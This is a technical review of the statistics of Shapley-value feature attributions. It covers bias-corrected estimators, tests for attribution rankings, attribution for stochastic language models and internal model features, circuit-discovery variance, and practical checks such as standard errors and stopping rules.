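With pure sampling noise, the middle term averages out and leaves the σ² described earlier. But the error of a learned function is often systematic, because learning methods smooth and shrink, so the middle term remains. Whitehouse and colleagues call this a first-order bias. Suppose φ is 1 everywhere and the function's error shrinks as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of rows. With 10,000 rows, the error is about 0.046 and the middle term is about 0.093. A confidence interval has a width on the order of 1/√n = 0.01, so it would almost certainly miss the true value.

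Their estimator adds two correction terms and works with pairs of independent rows, (X, Y) and (X′, Y′):

$$|\hat\phi(X)|^p+\hat\gamma(X)\big\{\psi(X,X';\hat\mu)-\hat\phi(X)\big\}+\hat\alpha(X')\big\{Y'-\hat\mu(X')\big\}$$

The γ̂ term corrects the learned SHAP curve. It uses ψ(X, X′; μ̂), the Shapley value at X against the single background row X′, computed from a fitted regression μ̂. For p = 2, the weight γ is 2φ. If φ = 1 and the curve gives 0.95, the uncorrected square is 0.9025. If μ̂ is accurate, the correction adds 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 on average, for a total of 0.9975. This removes the first-order error and leaves −e², where e = 0.05 is the curve's error.

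This correction relies on μ̂, which has its own errors, and the last term estimates them from the residuals Y′ − μ̂(X′). ψ evaluates μ̂ on combined rows, with some features from X and the rest from X′, but outcomes exist only for real rows. The weight α̂ therefore weights each real row by how common its feature values are among combined rows compared with real ones. The estimator averages this whole expression over all pairs of rows. For powers of 2 and above, Whitehouse and colleagues prove that the estimator is approximately normal around the true θ_p, provided that the learned parts come from separate data and are accurate enough. For example, the SHAP curve's error has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), a far weaker requirement than for the uncorrected estimate.

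For p = 1, the corner at zero causes trouble again, because the correction requires a derivative. They replace |φ| with the smooth function

$$|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$$

which equals 0 at φ = 0 and approaches |φ| as β|φ| grows. With β = 20, an attribution of 0.05 counts as 0.038, and one of 0.2 counts as almost exactly 0.2. The smoothing creates a downward bias of its own, so β has to increase with the sample size, but more slowly than √n, since a sharper corner magnifies errors in the learned curve. If |φ| has a bounded density near zero, β must also grow faster than n^(1/4). For 10,000 rows these rates are 10 and 100, and the theory does not fix the constants. Many people may have an attribution of exactly zero without invalidating the method.

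If the feature is irrelevant for everyone, the estimator's variance also goes to zero and the usual interval may fail. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the estimated variance, which makes the interval wider than necessary but keeps it valid.

The method needs an overlap assumption, which correlated features can easily violate. Any combined row that can occur must also be possible in the real data, and the density ratio of combined to real rows must not be too extreme. In the earlier data with a 45/5/5/45 split, the combination (0, 1) makes up 25% of combined rows but 5% of real ones, so each such real row counts five times. If the two features were always equal, the ratio would be infinite and no data could correct μ̂ on the missing combinations. Impossible rows therefore cause a statistical problem even for someone who accepts the marginal value function.

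Whitehouse and colleagues tested a related method for learning the SHAP curve, which also corrects for errors in μ̂. They did not check how often the confidence intervals contain the true value. The data had five correlated normal features and a nonlinear outcome, and the target was one feature's SHAP curve at 200 points. They report that the correction consistently improved accuracy. As the training data grew from 500 to 20,000 rows, the corrected learner's mean squared error fell from 0.681 to 0.141, and an uncorrected learner's from 1.745 to 0.288. This comparison overstates the benefit of the correction, because the corrected learner used all the data for both learning steps while the uncorrected one split them in half. The density ratios came from a normal model, which was correct for these data, so real data would probably be harder.

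### Rankings

Many readers ignore the sizes of the attributions and look only at their order. Suppose two features have true values of 0.10 and 0.09, and independent, normal estimates with standard errors of 0.01. The difference between the estimates has a standard error of 0.014, so the features appear in the wrong order with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.10-0.09}{\sqrt{0.01^2+0.01^2}}\right)=\Phi(-0.71)\approx24\%$$

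where Φ is the normal distribution function. Four times as many samples would cut this to 8%, and getting down to 1% would take about eleven times as many. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the original probability falls to 16%, and with a correlation of −0.5 it rises to 28%. Separate error bars for the two features are therefore not enough to work out how reliable their order is. Ranking changes between reruns are often just this effect.

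Taking the largest of several estimates also creates plug-in bias. If ten features all have a true value of 0.10, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.01, the largest estimate averages 0.115, even though each estimate is unbiased.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides tests that allow for this selection. They compare the top feature with each of the others, given that it ranked first. When the runner-up is the hardest to rule out, the test at an error rate α of 5% requires the gap between the top two estimates to be at least 1.96 times its standard error. In the example with 0.10 and 0.09, the gap is 0.71 standard errors if the estimates equal the true values, so the order would not pass. If the first place passes, the procedure tests the second against everything below it, and continues until a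 test fails. Another version tests only whether the top K features are the right ones, in any order.

They also estimate how many samples a comparison needs. For two features with estimates φ̂ᵢ and φ̂ⱼ and per-sample variances sᵢ² and sⱼ²,

$$n'=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(s_i^2+s_j^2)$$

If the standard errors of 0.01 came from 1,000 samples per feature, each per-sample variance is 0.1. At α = 10%, z is 1.645 and the formula gives about 5,400 samples per feature. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a margin of around 10%.

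Sampling until an ordinary test passes would raise the error rate, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. When a comparison between two features fails, the StableSHAP algorithm discards their samples and draws new ones. This suits estimators that sample each feature separately. KernelSHAP uses the same coalitions for all features, so SPRT-SHAP keeps the samples and applies a stricter sequential test.

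They tried the methods on neural networks for five data sets, with 30 predictions each and 50 runs per prediction. When they tested finished explanations, the error rate never exceeded the chosen level in any of 60 settings, but the tests could often confirm little. On the German credit data at α = 5%, they could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the predictions. StableSHAP stayed within its limits when finding the top two or five features. SPRT-SHAP was more cautious, and in nine of ten settings it could not confirm the order of the top five features for all the predictions within its budget.

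The tests assume that the estimates are unbiased, normal and independent, with known variances. Goldwasser and Hooker found that the mild correlations in KernelSHAP did no harm, but bias is more serious. They treated the most common ranking over repeated runs as the true one, which is reasonable only for unbiased estimators. Mean absolute SHAP is biased whenever the individual attributions are noisy. In the earlier example, the feature with no effect scored 0.04 and the feature with a real effect scored 0.03. With enough rows, the tests would confirm that incorrect order with high confidence.

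## Attribution for language models with random outputs

Unlike a credit model, which returns the same score every time it runs on the same row, a language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Before computing Shapley values for such a model, the analyst has to decide which parts of the prompt count as features, how to turn an answer into a number, and how to handle the randomness.

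### Features and scores

The features can be tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads), sentences or whole documents. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) divides a programming prompt into parts such as the task description and each requirement, because developers do not think about a prompt one token at a time. Larger features also make exact calculation possible, since six parts have 64 coalitions, while 60 tokens have about 10^18. But the result does not show which words within a part mattered.

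The simplest score is the log-probability of a fixed answer. If the answer consists of the tokens y₁, …, y_T, and x_S is the prompt with only the features in S, then

$$v(S)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\big(y_t\mid x_S,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

One pass through the model gives every term, so this v(S) contains no sampling noise, but computing it requires access to the model's probabilities. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related score for single tokens. The score is the log of the ratio between the response's probability with the actual token and its probability when any token in the vocabulary could take that token's place.

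Even small changes to the score can reorder the features. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) explains the same output token through its logit (the model's raw score for the token), its log-probability and its probability. The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62. At any single input, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability are proportional, so they rank the tokens identically. The rankings can differ when a method combines gradients from several inputs, as Integrated Gradients does.

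When the correct answer is known, its log-probability can serve as the score. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this score in one experiment with models that answer questions about images. If the model answered wrongly, the attributions show what raised or lowered the probability of the correct answer, rather than why the model gave the answer it did.

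Some methods avoid running the language model on shortened prompts. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values for one token of an answer, but it computes them for a nearest-neighbour classifier, so they may be wrong for the language model. In the classifier, each token in the source text votes for itself as the next token, and only the votes of tokens with the most relevant preceding text count. The value v(S) is 1 if the answer's token wins the vote among the tokens in S.

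### When the reference is one sampled answer

Users who cannot see a model's probabilities often compare texts instead. They run the full prompt once, keep the answer as a reference, and score each coalition by how similar its answer is to the reference. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) compares the answers to all its altered prompts with one sampled reference answer.

Suppose a model reads a patient's symptoms, fever and cough, and answers either "flu" or "cold". It answers "flu" with probability 0.5 if the prompt lists no symptoms, 0.8 for fever alone, 0.2 for cough alone and 0.6 for both. The similarity is 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average scores and the resulting Shapley values for each possible reference.

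| Reference answer | No symptoms | Fever | Cough | Both | φ, fever | φ, cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| Cold | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.35 | 0.25 |

Both rows are correct. One explains what makes "flu" more likely and the other what makes "cold" more likely. A user who runs the program twice will get different references 48% of the time, and the two explanations will then have opposite signs, no matter how many coalitions the program samples. Averaging over many references gives 0.07 for fever and −0.05 for cough, because the two explanations largely cancel. It is usually better to fix the reference and name it in the explanation.

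Reusing the reference as the full prompt's answer causes a separate bias. The full prompt then always scores 1, although a fresh answer would match "flu" only 60% of the time. With d features, this adds 0.4/d to every attribution, so here fever gets 0.55 and cough gets −0.05. The features keep the same order, but one that counts against the answer can get a positive score. Drawing a fresh answer for the full prompt removes the bias.

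The similarity measure also affects the target. Vitale and colleagues describe TokenSHAP, an earlier method that compares answers by their words and gives rare words more weight. A reworded answer with the same meaning therefore gets a lower score. A model's answers may also shift after edits that should make no difference, so *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing the effect of those edits with the effect of a targeted edit, such as changing a person's gender.

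Vitale and colleagues tested their method, FeatureSHAP, by adding irrelevant text to prompts and keeping only the additions that left the answer unchanged. FeatureSHAP assigned these additions negligible credit. This is encouraging, but text that leaves the answer to the full prompt unchanged can still have a nonzero Shapley value, as the earlier OR example showed.

### Redrawing and caching in llmSHAP

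*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which properties of the Shapley value still hold when each coalition's score, h(S), is a random draw. Its standard version draws a new answer each time the formula uses a coalition, even if another feature's calculation has already used it.

Suppose there are two features. The empty prompt always scores 0, the full prompt always scores 1, and each feature alone scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. Let A and A′ be separate draws for feature 1 alone, and B and B′ separate draws for feature 2 alone. The estimates are

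$$\hat\phi_1=\tfrac12A+\tfrac12(1-B),\qquad \hat\phi_2=\tfrac12B'+\tfrac12(1-A')$$

and their sum is

$$\hat\phi_1+\hat\phi_2=1+\tfrac12(A-A')+\tfrac12(B'-B)$$

The sum should be 1, but it can be anything from 0 to 2 and equals 1 in only three runs out of eight. Additivity still holds on average, because A and A′ have the same mean, as do B and B′. The same is true for any number of features. The Shapley formula is linear, so if v̄(S) is the average of h(S) over many draws, then

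$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi_i]=\phi_i(\bar v),\qquad \sum_i\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi_i]=\bar v(D)-\bar v(\varnothing)$$

Caching stores one draw for each coalition and reuses it for every feature. Then A′ = A and B′ = B, so the attributions always sum to 1, but they are no more accurate. If A = 1 and B = 0, the cached attributions are 1 and 0, while the correct values for the average scores are ½ and ½. The formula for one feature's attribution uses each coalition exactly once, so reusing the draws for other features leaves its variance at 1/8.

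*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) describes a similar situation, in which each random realisation defines its own deterministic game. A cache of model outputs fixes one such game, and the attributions computed from it satisfy Shapley's axioms for that game. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is. Rerunning the calculation from the same cache gives the same numbers, so anyone checking for noise has to start with an empty cache. Even a word with no effect on the model's answers will usually get a non-zero attribution, because the outputs for coalitions with and without it are drawn separately.

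What caching does save is model calls. With ten features, the standard version needs 10,240 calls and the cached version 1,024. Some of the savings can go towards repeated draws, which do reduce the noise. If each score has variance τ², and the program averages n independent draws for every coalition, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{2\tau^2}{n\,d^2}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{d-1}{k}^{-1}$$

With ten features and one draw per coalition, the typical error is 0.22τ. About 86% of the variance in a feature's attribution comes from four coalitions: the empty prompt, the feature alone, the full prompt, and the full prompt without that feature. Across all ten features, there are only 22 such coalitions. Drawing nine more answers for each of them takes 198 extra calls and removes more than three-quarters of the variance. The attributions remain additive if every feature's attribution uses the same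 averages. The program should average the scores themselves, since taking the logarithm of an estimated success rate, for example, would bring back plug-in bias.

### A shortcut that changes the game

Even 2^d calls soon become too many. Naudot and colleagues therefore consider a sliding-window method, which computes Shapley values within a few neighbouring features at a time and averages each feature's values over the windows that contain it. With ten features and windows of three, this takes at most 64 calls.

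Their example has four features, a, b, c and d, and no randomness. The pairs {a, b} and {b, c} each score 1, all four together score 2, and every other coalition scores 0. With windows of two, a and b each get ½ in {a, b}, b and c each get ½ in {b, c}, and c and d each get 0 in {c, d}. Averaging each feature's credit over the windows that contain it gives ½, ½, ¼ and 0, which sum to 5/4 instead of 2. Features a and c have identical roles, but a gets twice as much credit because c is also in a window where it contributes nothing.

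This calculation treats features outside the window as absent. The llmSHAP algorithm keeps them present, which gives different attributions again:

| Calculation | a | b | c | d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Windows of two, other features absent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 5/4 |
| Windows of two, other features present | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 13/4 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

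Each window calculation has a target of its own, which depends on the order in which the features appear in the prompt.

Naudot and colleagues compared the methods on prompts that listed a patient's symptoms and asked GPT-4.1 mini for the likely disease. They treated each symptom as a feature and set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to a low 0.2. A second model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the score was the similarity between that list and the list for the answer to the full prompt.

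They used the version with independent redraws as the gold standard. As the number of symptoms varied, similarity to the gold standard was most stable for the cached attributions, least stable for leave-one-out, and in between for windows of three. Between four and ten symptoms, running time grew exponentially for the gold-standard and cached versions and roughly linearly for the other two. Because the gold standard is a noisy run with the same variance per feature as the cached version, the comparison measures how well the methods agree. Testing their accuracy would require a reference averaged over many runs.

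### Deleting and masking text

Removing "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a natural sentence with the opposite meaning, but removing "film" leaves an ungrammatical one. Replacing words with a placeholder keeps the length the same, but it can also give the model text unlike anything in its training data. The marginal value function has the same problem when it creates impossible rows.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study *missingness bias*, a systematic shift in a model's predictions when features are missing. In one example, an image classifier correctly finds a brain tumour, but changes its prediction to "healthy" after they black out irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible. They measure the bias by how much the frequencies of the predicted classes change when they mask features at random.

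The MCal correction leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear transformation to its output scores, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the original inputs. MCal consistently reduced the measured bias on medical images, tables and text, including exam questions given to the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fitting a separate correction for each proportion of masked features worked better than using a single correction for all proportions.

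The measure can also be high when the model is correct. Suppose 60% of patients are healthy and a perfect model receives fully masked inputs. It should give every patient a 60% chance of being healthy, so its predicted class is "healthy" for everyone. The predicted classes shift from 60/40 to 100/0, which gives a measured bias of 0.51 even though the probabilities are right. Because MCal is designed to bring predictions back to the original even when the masked words were decisive, it may also remove some of the effect that an attribution is supposed to measure.

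### Preferences for positions and words

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) looked for attribution methods that favour certain positions or words. They fine-tuned two text classifiers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so neither position nor wording carried any information about the label. They trained each model with ten random seeds and recorded which token each of six attribution methods gave the most credit.

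The position preference score is the distance between the distribution of top tokens and an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT, plain gradients scored 0.39 to 0.53 on the three data sets, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.11 to 0.23. ModernBERT had weaker position preferences than BERT on two of the data sets, but stronger word preferences on all three.

A network trained on random labels can still be sensitive to some positions by chance, and an accurate attribution would show that. The differences between methods on the same network suggest that the methods introduce biases, but do not show which method is right.

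Their other experiment used real text about causes and effects. Each input had three sentences, which they presented in all six orders. Each sentence therefore appeared equally often in each position, so the content could not explain a preference for one position. The models classified these texts almost perfectly, yet the attributions for BERT slightly favoured the last sentence, especially when no sentence described a cause. Here too, some of this bias may come from BERT itself. Someone explaining a long prompt can run the same check by reordering its documents, if their order should not affect the answer.

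### Learned explainers

A tree proxy has to be fitted again for every prediction. A *learned explainer* is a network that someone trains once to output attributions for any new input. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues built one, Seq2SHAP, for models that answer questions about images. They wanted to measure how strongly a model relies on what usually goes with the words in a question, as when it answers "yellow" for a banana that is visibly another colour. Their value function is

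$$v(S)=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_\varnothing)-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_S)$$

where p_text is the model's distribution over the possible answers when it receives only the text, p_S is its distribution for coalition S, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. A feature with a positive attribution pulls the model towards the answer it would give without the image. The calculation uses probabilities directly, so v(S) has no noise from sampled answers.

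Seq2SHAP is a model trained to predict KernelSHAP's attribution estimates from the language model's internal activations. The estimates used for training came from running the language model on 512 random coalitions for each question. Explaining a new question takes 0.13 seconds, compared with 23.4 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions.

The accuracy test for Seq2SHAP used a summary score for each question, which combines the average attributions of the text and the image. On 64 questions from a data set not used in training, Seq2SHAP's scores had a correlation of 0.989 with those from 1,500 coalitions. KernelSHAP reached 0.994 with only 200 coalitions. Errors for individual tokens can cancel in the summary score, so these correlations do not establish how accurate the token attributions are.

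A network that minimizes squared error learns the average of its targets, so unbiased noise in the training estimates cancels over enough examples. The noise does not cancel exactly for Seq2SHAP, because it is trained to match the direction of each set of attributions and the summary score, which are both nonlinear functions of the estimates. Any bias that the estimates share will also carry over, and the explainer may do badly on questions unlike those in its training data. Seq2SHAP returns the same numbers on every run and shifts them to the correct total, so neither a rerun nor an additivity check would reveal these errors. Comparing a few token attributions with long KernelSHAP runs would reveal them.

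The explainer's output also depends on how features were removed in its training data. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compared six ways to remove an image. Blocking the model's attention to the image came closest to reproducing the model's answers without an image, with a KL distance of 0.37. The other methods, which included blurring and black patches, had distances of 1.4 to 3.3. The average summary score ranged from −0.33 to −0.61 depending on the method, although all six ranked the questions similarly.

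### Attribution to features inside the model

Researchers also attribute outputs to a model's internal activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites these activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features correspond to recognizable concepts. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on 32,768 such features from one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019.

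They trained probes (small classifiers) to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probes. They then changed features inside GPT-2, either by setting a feature to zero (*ablation*) or by adding a fixed amount to it (*steering*). They measured the effect as the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

For a probe with one hidden layer, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. SHAP correlated with the size of the steering effects at only 0.28 and did not reliably predict their direction. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they have found the features that drive GPT-2. But SHAP was explaining the probe, and GPT-2 may not use the same information in the same way, so even exact attributions for the probe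 could fail to predict the steering effects.

For their linear probe, the attributions were exact, but averaging them over reviews created another problem. The average for feature j is

$$\bar\phi_j=w_j(\bar x_j-\mu_j)$$

where w_j is the probe's weight, x̄_j the feature's mean over 2,000 reviews, and μ_j its mean over 100 background reviews. Both samples come from the same collection, so with unlimited data the two means would be equal and every average attribution would be zero. The sign of the average is mostly chance, which explains why its correlation with the direction of the steering effects was close to zero (−0.05). The probe's weights did much better, at 0.41. Attributions for individual reviews avoid this cancellation, and they predicted the direction of ablation effects better than the averages did.

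Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from, either by adding a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or by deleting the only sentiment word. They then checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features whose activations had changed. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. SHAP's AUROC was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions.

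A deletion appears to spread small changes over many features. It may also matter that a feature switched off by the deletion can receive little credit in the shortened sentence. A user who wants to know what a missing word would have contributed should explain the difference between the original and shortened sentences, with the original as the baseline.

### Sampling variance in circuits

A *circuit* is a small set of connections inside a model that accounts for most of its behaviour on a task. Researchers can score a connection exactly with leave-one-out attribution, in which they run the model on a normal prompt, replace the connection's signal with its signal from an altered prompt, and record the change in output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to approximate all the scores at once. Researchers then average each connection's scores over many prompts and keep the connections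 with the largest averages.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the scores of connections vary across prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score was often about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the two are equal, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to about 10% of the mean, but connections near the cut-off can still move in and out of the circuit.

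When the prompts were resampled 100 times, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. Choices of method could matter even more. For one task in a version of Llama 3.2, changing how the scores were averaged and how the signals were replaced reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.09.

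*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) improves on a version of EAP that uses Integrated Gradients. That version weights the gradient equally at each step between the altered prompt and the normal one, even if the signal changes much more in some steps than in others. Suppose a signal a = x² contributes a² to the output as x goes from 0 to 1. Its true effect is 1, but equal weights give 2/3, so its connection would rank below one whose true and estimated effects are both 0.8. The paper's method, CEAP, weights the gradient at each step by how much the signal changes there, which gives 1. In tests with four samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from the older method.

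The direction of the replacement also affects which components are found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that in circuits that work like an AND, corrupting one part of a working run reveals all the components, while restoring one part of a corrupted run reveals only the output. In the two-feature AND, removing either feature from the full coalition lowers the output from 1 to 0, but adding either to the empty coalition leaves it at 0.

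Wu and colleagues also found that a prompt's wording can determine which circuit the model uses. When GPT-2 Small had to match a verb to its subject, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Méloux and colleagues found a much higher overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing prompts, but they compared circuits averaged over whole data sets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts. An average over mixed templates can be very stable and still describe a combination of connections that the model does not use for any single prompt.

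## Checking and reporting an estimate

An attribution can be stable across runs, add up to the right total and still be wrong. Different checks catch different errors, so it makes sense to test the program first, then measure the noise in its estimates, then check whether the conclusion depends on choices made before sampling began.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
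| 1. Compare with exact values on a small problem | Estimator bias, programming errors | Unrepresentative background rows, target mismatch, bias that appears only with more features |
| 2. Estimate standard errors | Random error from sampling coalitions | Bias, target mismatch, and background error if the rows stay the same |
| 3. Change the coalition seed, background rows and training seed separately | How much each one moves the result | Any bias that all the runs share, target mismatch |
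| 4. Change the value function or comparison group | Whether the conclusion depends on the target | Which target fits the question |

### Exact answers on small problems

With few features, a program can evaluate every coalition and compute the Shapley values exactly for the given background rows. ModelOriented, which distributes the R package kernelshap, says this takes (2^d − 2)N model evaluations for d features and N background rows, and advises against it for more than ten features. With ten features and 100 rows, it takes 102,200 evaluations. For a model with 50 features, the user can hold 40 of them at their values in x and enumerate the coalitions of the other ten.

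Linear models also have known attributions, but they are too easy a test. Paired sampling is exact even with pairwise interactions, so a useful test needs an interaction among at least three features. The earlier four-feature game, whose exact attributions are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), would reveal errors that don't appear with a linear model.

Measuring bias takes many runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.02, the average of 400 runs has a standard error of 0.001, enough to detect a bias of about 0.002 or more. The average must use signed errors. The formula that Mayer and Wüthrich print for "empirical bias" averages absolute errors, so it gives a positive number even for an unbiased estimator.

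A long run of the same estimator is a weaker reference than full enumeration, because a bias that does not shrink with more samples, such as the one from a fixed ℓ1 penalty, affects both the long run and the short one.

### Why additivity is weak evidence

Many users check that the attributions sum to v(D) − v(∅). This check can hardly fail for the usual Shapley estimators, even when the program evaluates few coalitions, because KernelSHAP fixes the total in its regression and the feature contributions in each sampled order add up to it.

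Mayer and Wüthrich's five-feature example shows how little the sum proves. They compared the exact values with an estimate from one feature order and its reverse:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.112 | 0.600 | 0.784 | −0.726 |
| One order and its reverse | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.552 | 1.481 | 0.343 | −0.726 |

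The estimate gives feature 4 about two and a half times its correct share and feature 5 less than half its share, yet the totals match. Sarpong and Commey call this check trivial for any method that satisfies additivity by construction.

A wrong total is still worth investigating, because the program may have mixed probabilities with log-odds or explained a different version of the model. Hwang and colleagues found that the reconstructed output for one neural network on the Give Me Some Credit dataset differed by up to 0.216 between separate runs, so the background rows may not account for all of the distances reported earlier.

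### Standard errors and when to stop

For permutation sampling, the standard error is the standard deviation of a feature's contributions across orders, divided by the square root of the number of orders. With paired sampling, each order and its reverse count as one draw.

KernelSHAP fits a single regression to all its coalitions, so it has no separate estimates to compare. Covert and Lee suggest also fitting the regression to several independent batches of m coalitions while the program collects n coalitions, then computing the covariance of the batch results. Multiplying this covariance by m/n approximates the covariance of the full estimate. The method assumes that variance falls as 1/n, which matched their experiments. The reported attributions should come from the regression on all n coalitions, because an average over small batches would keep the larger bias of a small batch.

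Mayer and Wüthrich's formula needs only one run:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi)\approx\frac1m\,J^{-1}HJ^{-1},\qquad J=\mathbb{E}[uu^\top],\quad H=\mathbb{E}[r^2\,uu^\top]$$

Here m is the number of sampled coalitions, r is the part of v that the additive fit leaves unexplained, and u is the coalition written as zeros and ones, with the last entry removed and subtracted from each of the others. Sample averages can replace the expectations, and the regression's residuals can replace r, so the formula requires no extra model calls. The formula covers the first d − 1 features. The last attribution equals the fixed total minus the others, so its variance is the sum of all the entries in the matrix.

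For paired sampling, m is the number of pairs, and r is half the difference between the residuals of a coalition and its complement. Treating the two as independent draws can make the standard error almost 30% too small when all the remaining interactions are odd, and makes it much too large when even interactions dominate.

Covert and Lee stop sampling when the largest standard error is a small fraction t of the range of the attributions:

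$$\max_i \mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_i)<t\,\big(\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i\big)$$

If the attributions run from −0.08 to 0.12 and t is 0.01, sampling continues until every standard error is below 0.002. The same quantities can be used to forecast how many more samples are needed. Standard errors fall as 1/√m, so cutting one from 0.02 to 0.005 takes (0.02/0.005)² = 16 times the samples. A run that has sampled 2,000 coalitions would need 30,000 more. In Covert and Lee's tests, early forecasts tended to be too high, but they improved as samples accumulated.

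The choice of estimator strongly affects when the rule is satisfied. On German Credit, Covert and Lee found that unbiased KernelSHAP without pairing needed about 17,000 times as many samples as the original KernelSHAP with pairing to reach the same mean squared error.

The R package *kernelshap* applies this stopping rule, with a default t of 0.005 for KernelSHAP and 0.01 for permutation sampling. According to ModelOriented, the Python package shap uses a similar permutation method but doesn't report standard errors or stop early, so users have to estimate the errors themselves.

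Meeting the threshold doesn't establish the order of the features. With standard errors of 0.002, attributions of 0.051 and 0.050 could easily switch order, so a claim about their order needs one of the ranking tests described earlier. These standard errors also leave out the error from the background rows if every coalition uses the same rows.

### Changing one source of variation at a time

To measure coalition noise, the user keeps the model and background rows fixed and repeats the run with new coalitions. To measure background noise, they keep the coalitions fixed and draw new rows. Setting a seed may not keep the coalitions fixed. Hwang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's coalition seed had no effect when the program sampled only some of the coalitions. Saving the list of coalitions, or enumerating all of them, avoids the problem.

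Suppose an attribution has a standard deviation of 0.004 when only the coalitions change and 0.015 when only the rows change. If the two sources are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(0.004² + 0.015²) ≈ 0.016. Using four times as many coalitions would reduce it only to 0.015, while using four times as many rows would reduce it to 0.009. A user who changed both in every rerun would see only the combined figure and could not tell from it which to increase.

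Five runs give only a rough idea of the scatter. For normally distributed results, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one.

Changing the training seed produces a different model, so the new attributions describe that model rather than the original. A bank explaining why it refused a loan needs the attributions for the model that made the decision, and differences between retrained models are not errors in that explanation. Those differences matter for claims about the data, such as which features predict default.

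The effect of retraining varies widely. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds. The order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable on a fixed test set. This rose to 37% when each seed also had its own train-test split, so an experiment that changed both would overstate how much instability comes from the models. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) found much more agreement on data from elite football, with an average rank correlation between training runs of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for a neural network. Those correlations cover the whole list of features, so a few changes near the top could still occur.

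### How much SHAP changed over five runs

Hwang and colleagues reran explanations on four data sets: German Credit (988 applicants), Diabetes (392 patients), ACS Income (45,960 people) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers). They trained decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. In the main comparison they explained each prediction five times, with 100 background rows per run, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

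To judge whether a disagreement was large, they built two models of random explanations. One divides a total credit of 0.4 at random among the features, with more going to a leading group. The other takes a common ranking and shuffles it slightly. They varied the settings of each model and used the smallest resulting average disagreement as the baseline.

The share of comparisons in which the distance between two explanations exceeded its baseline rounded to 0% on every data set. On Give Me Some Credit, however, the top-three lists exceeded theirs in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and on how the researchers chose the rows. (K-means backgrounds varied less, but with the bias described earlier.)

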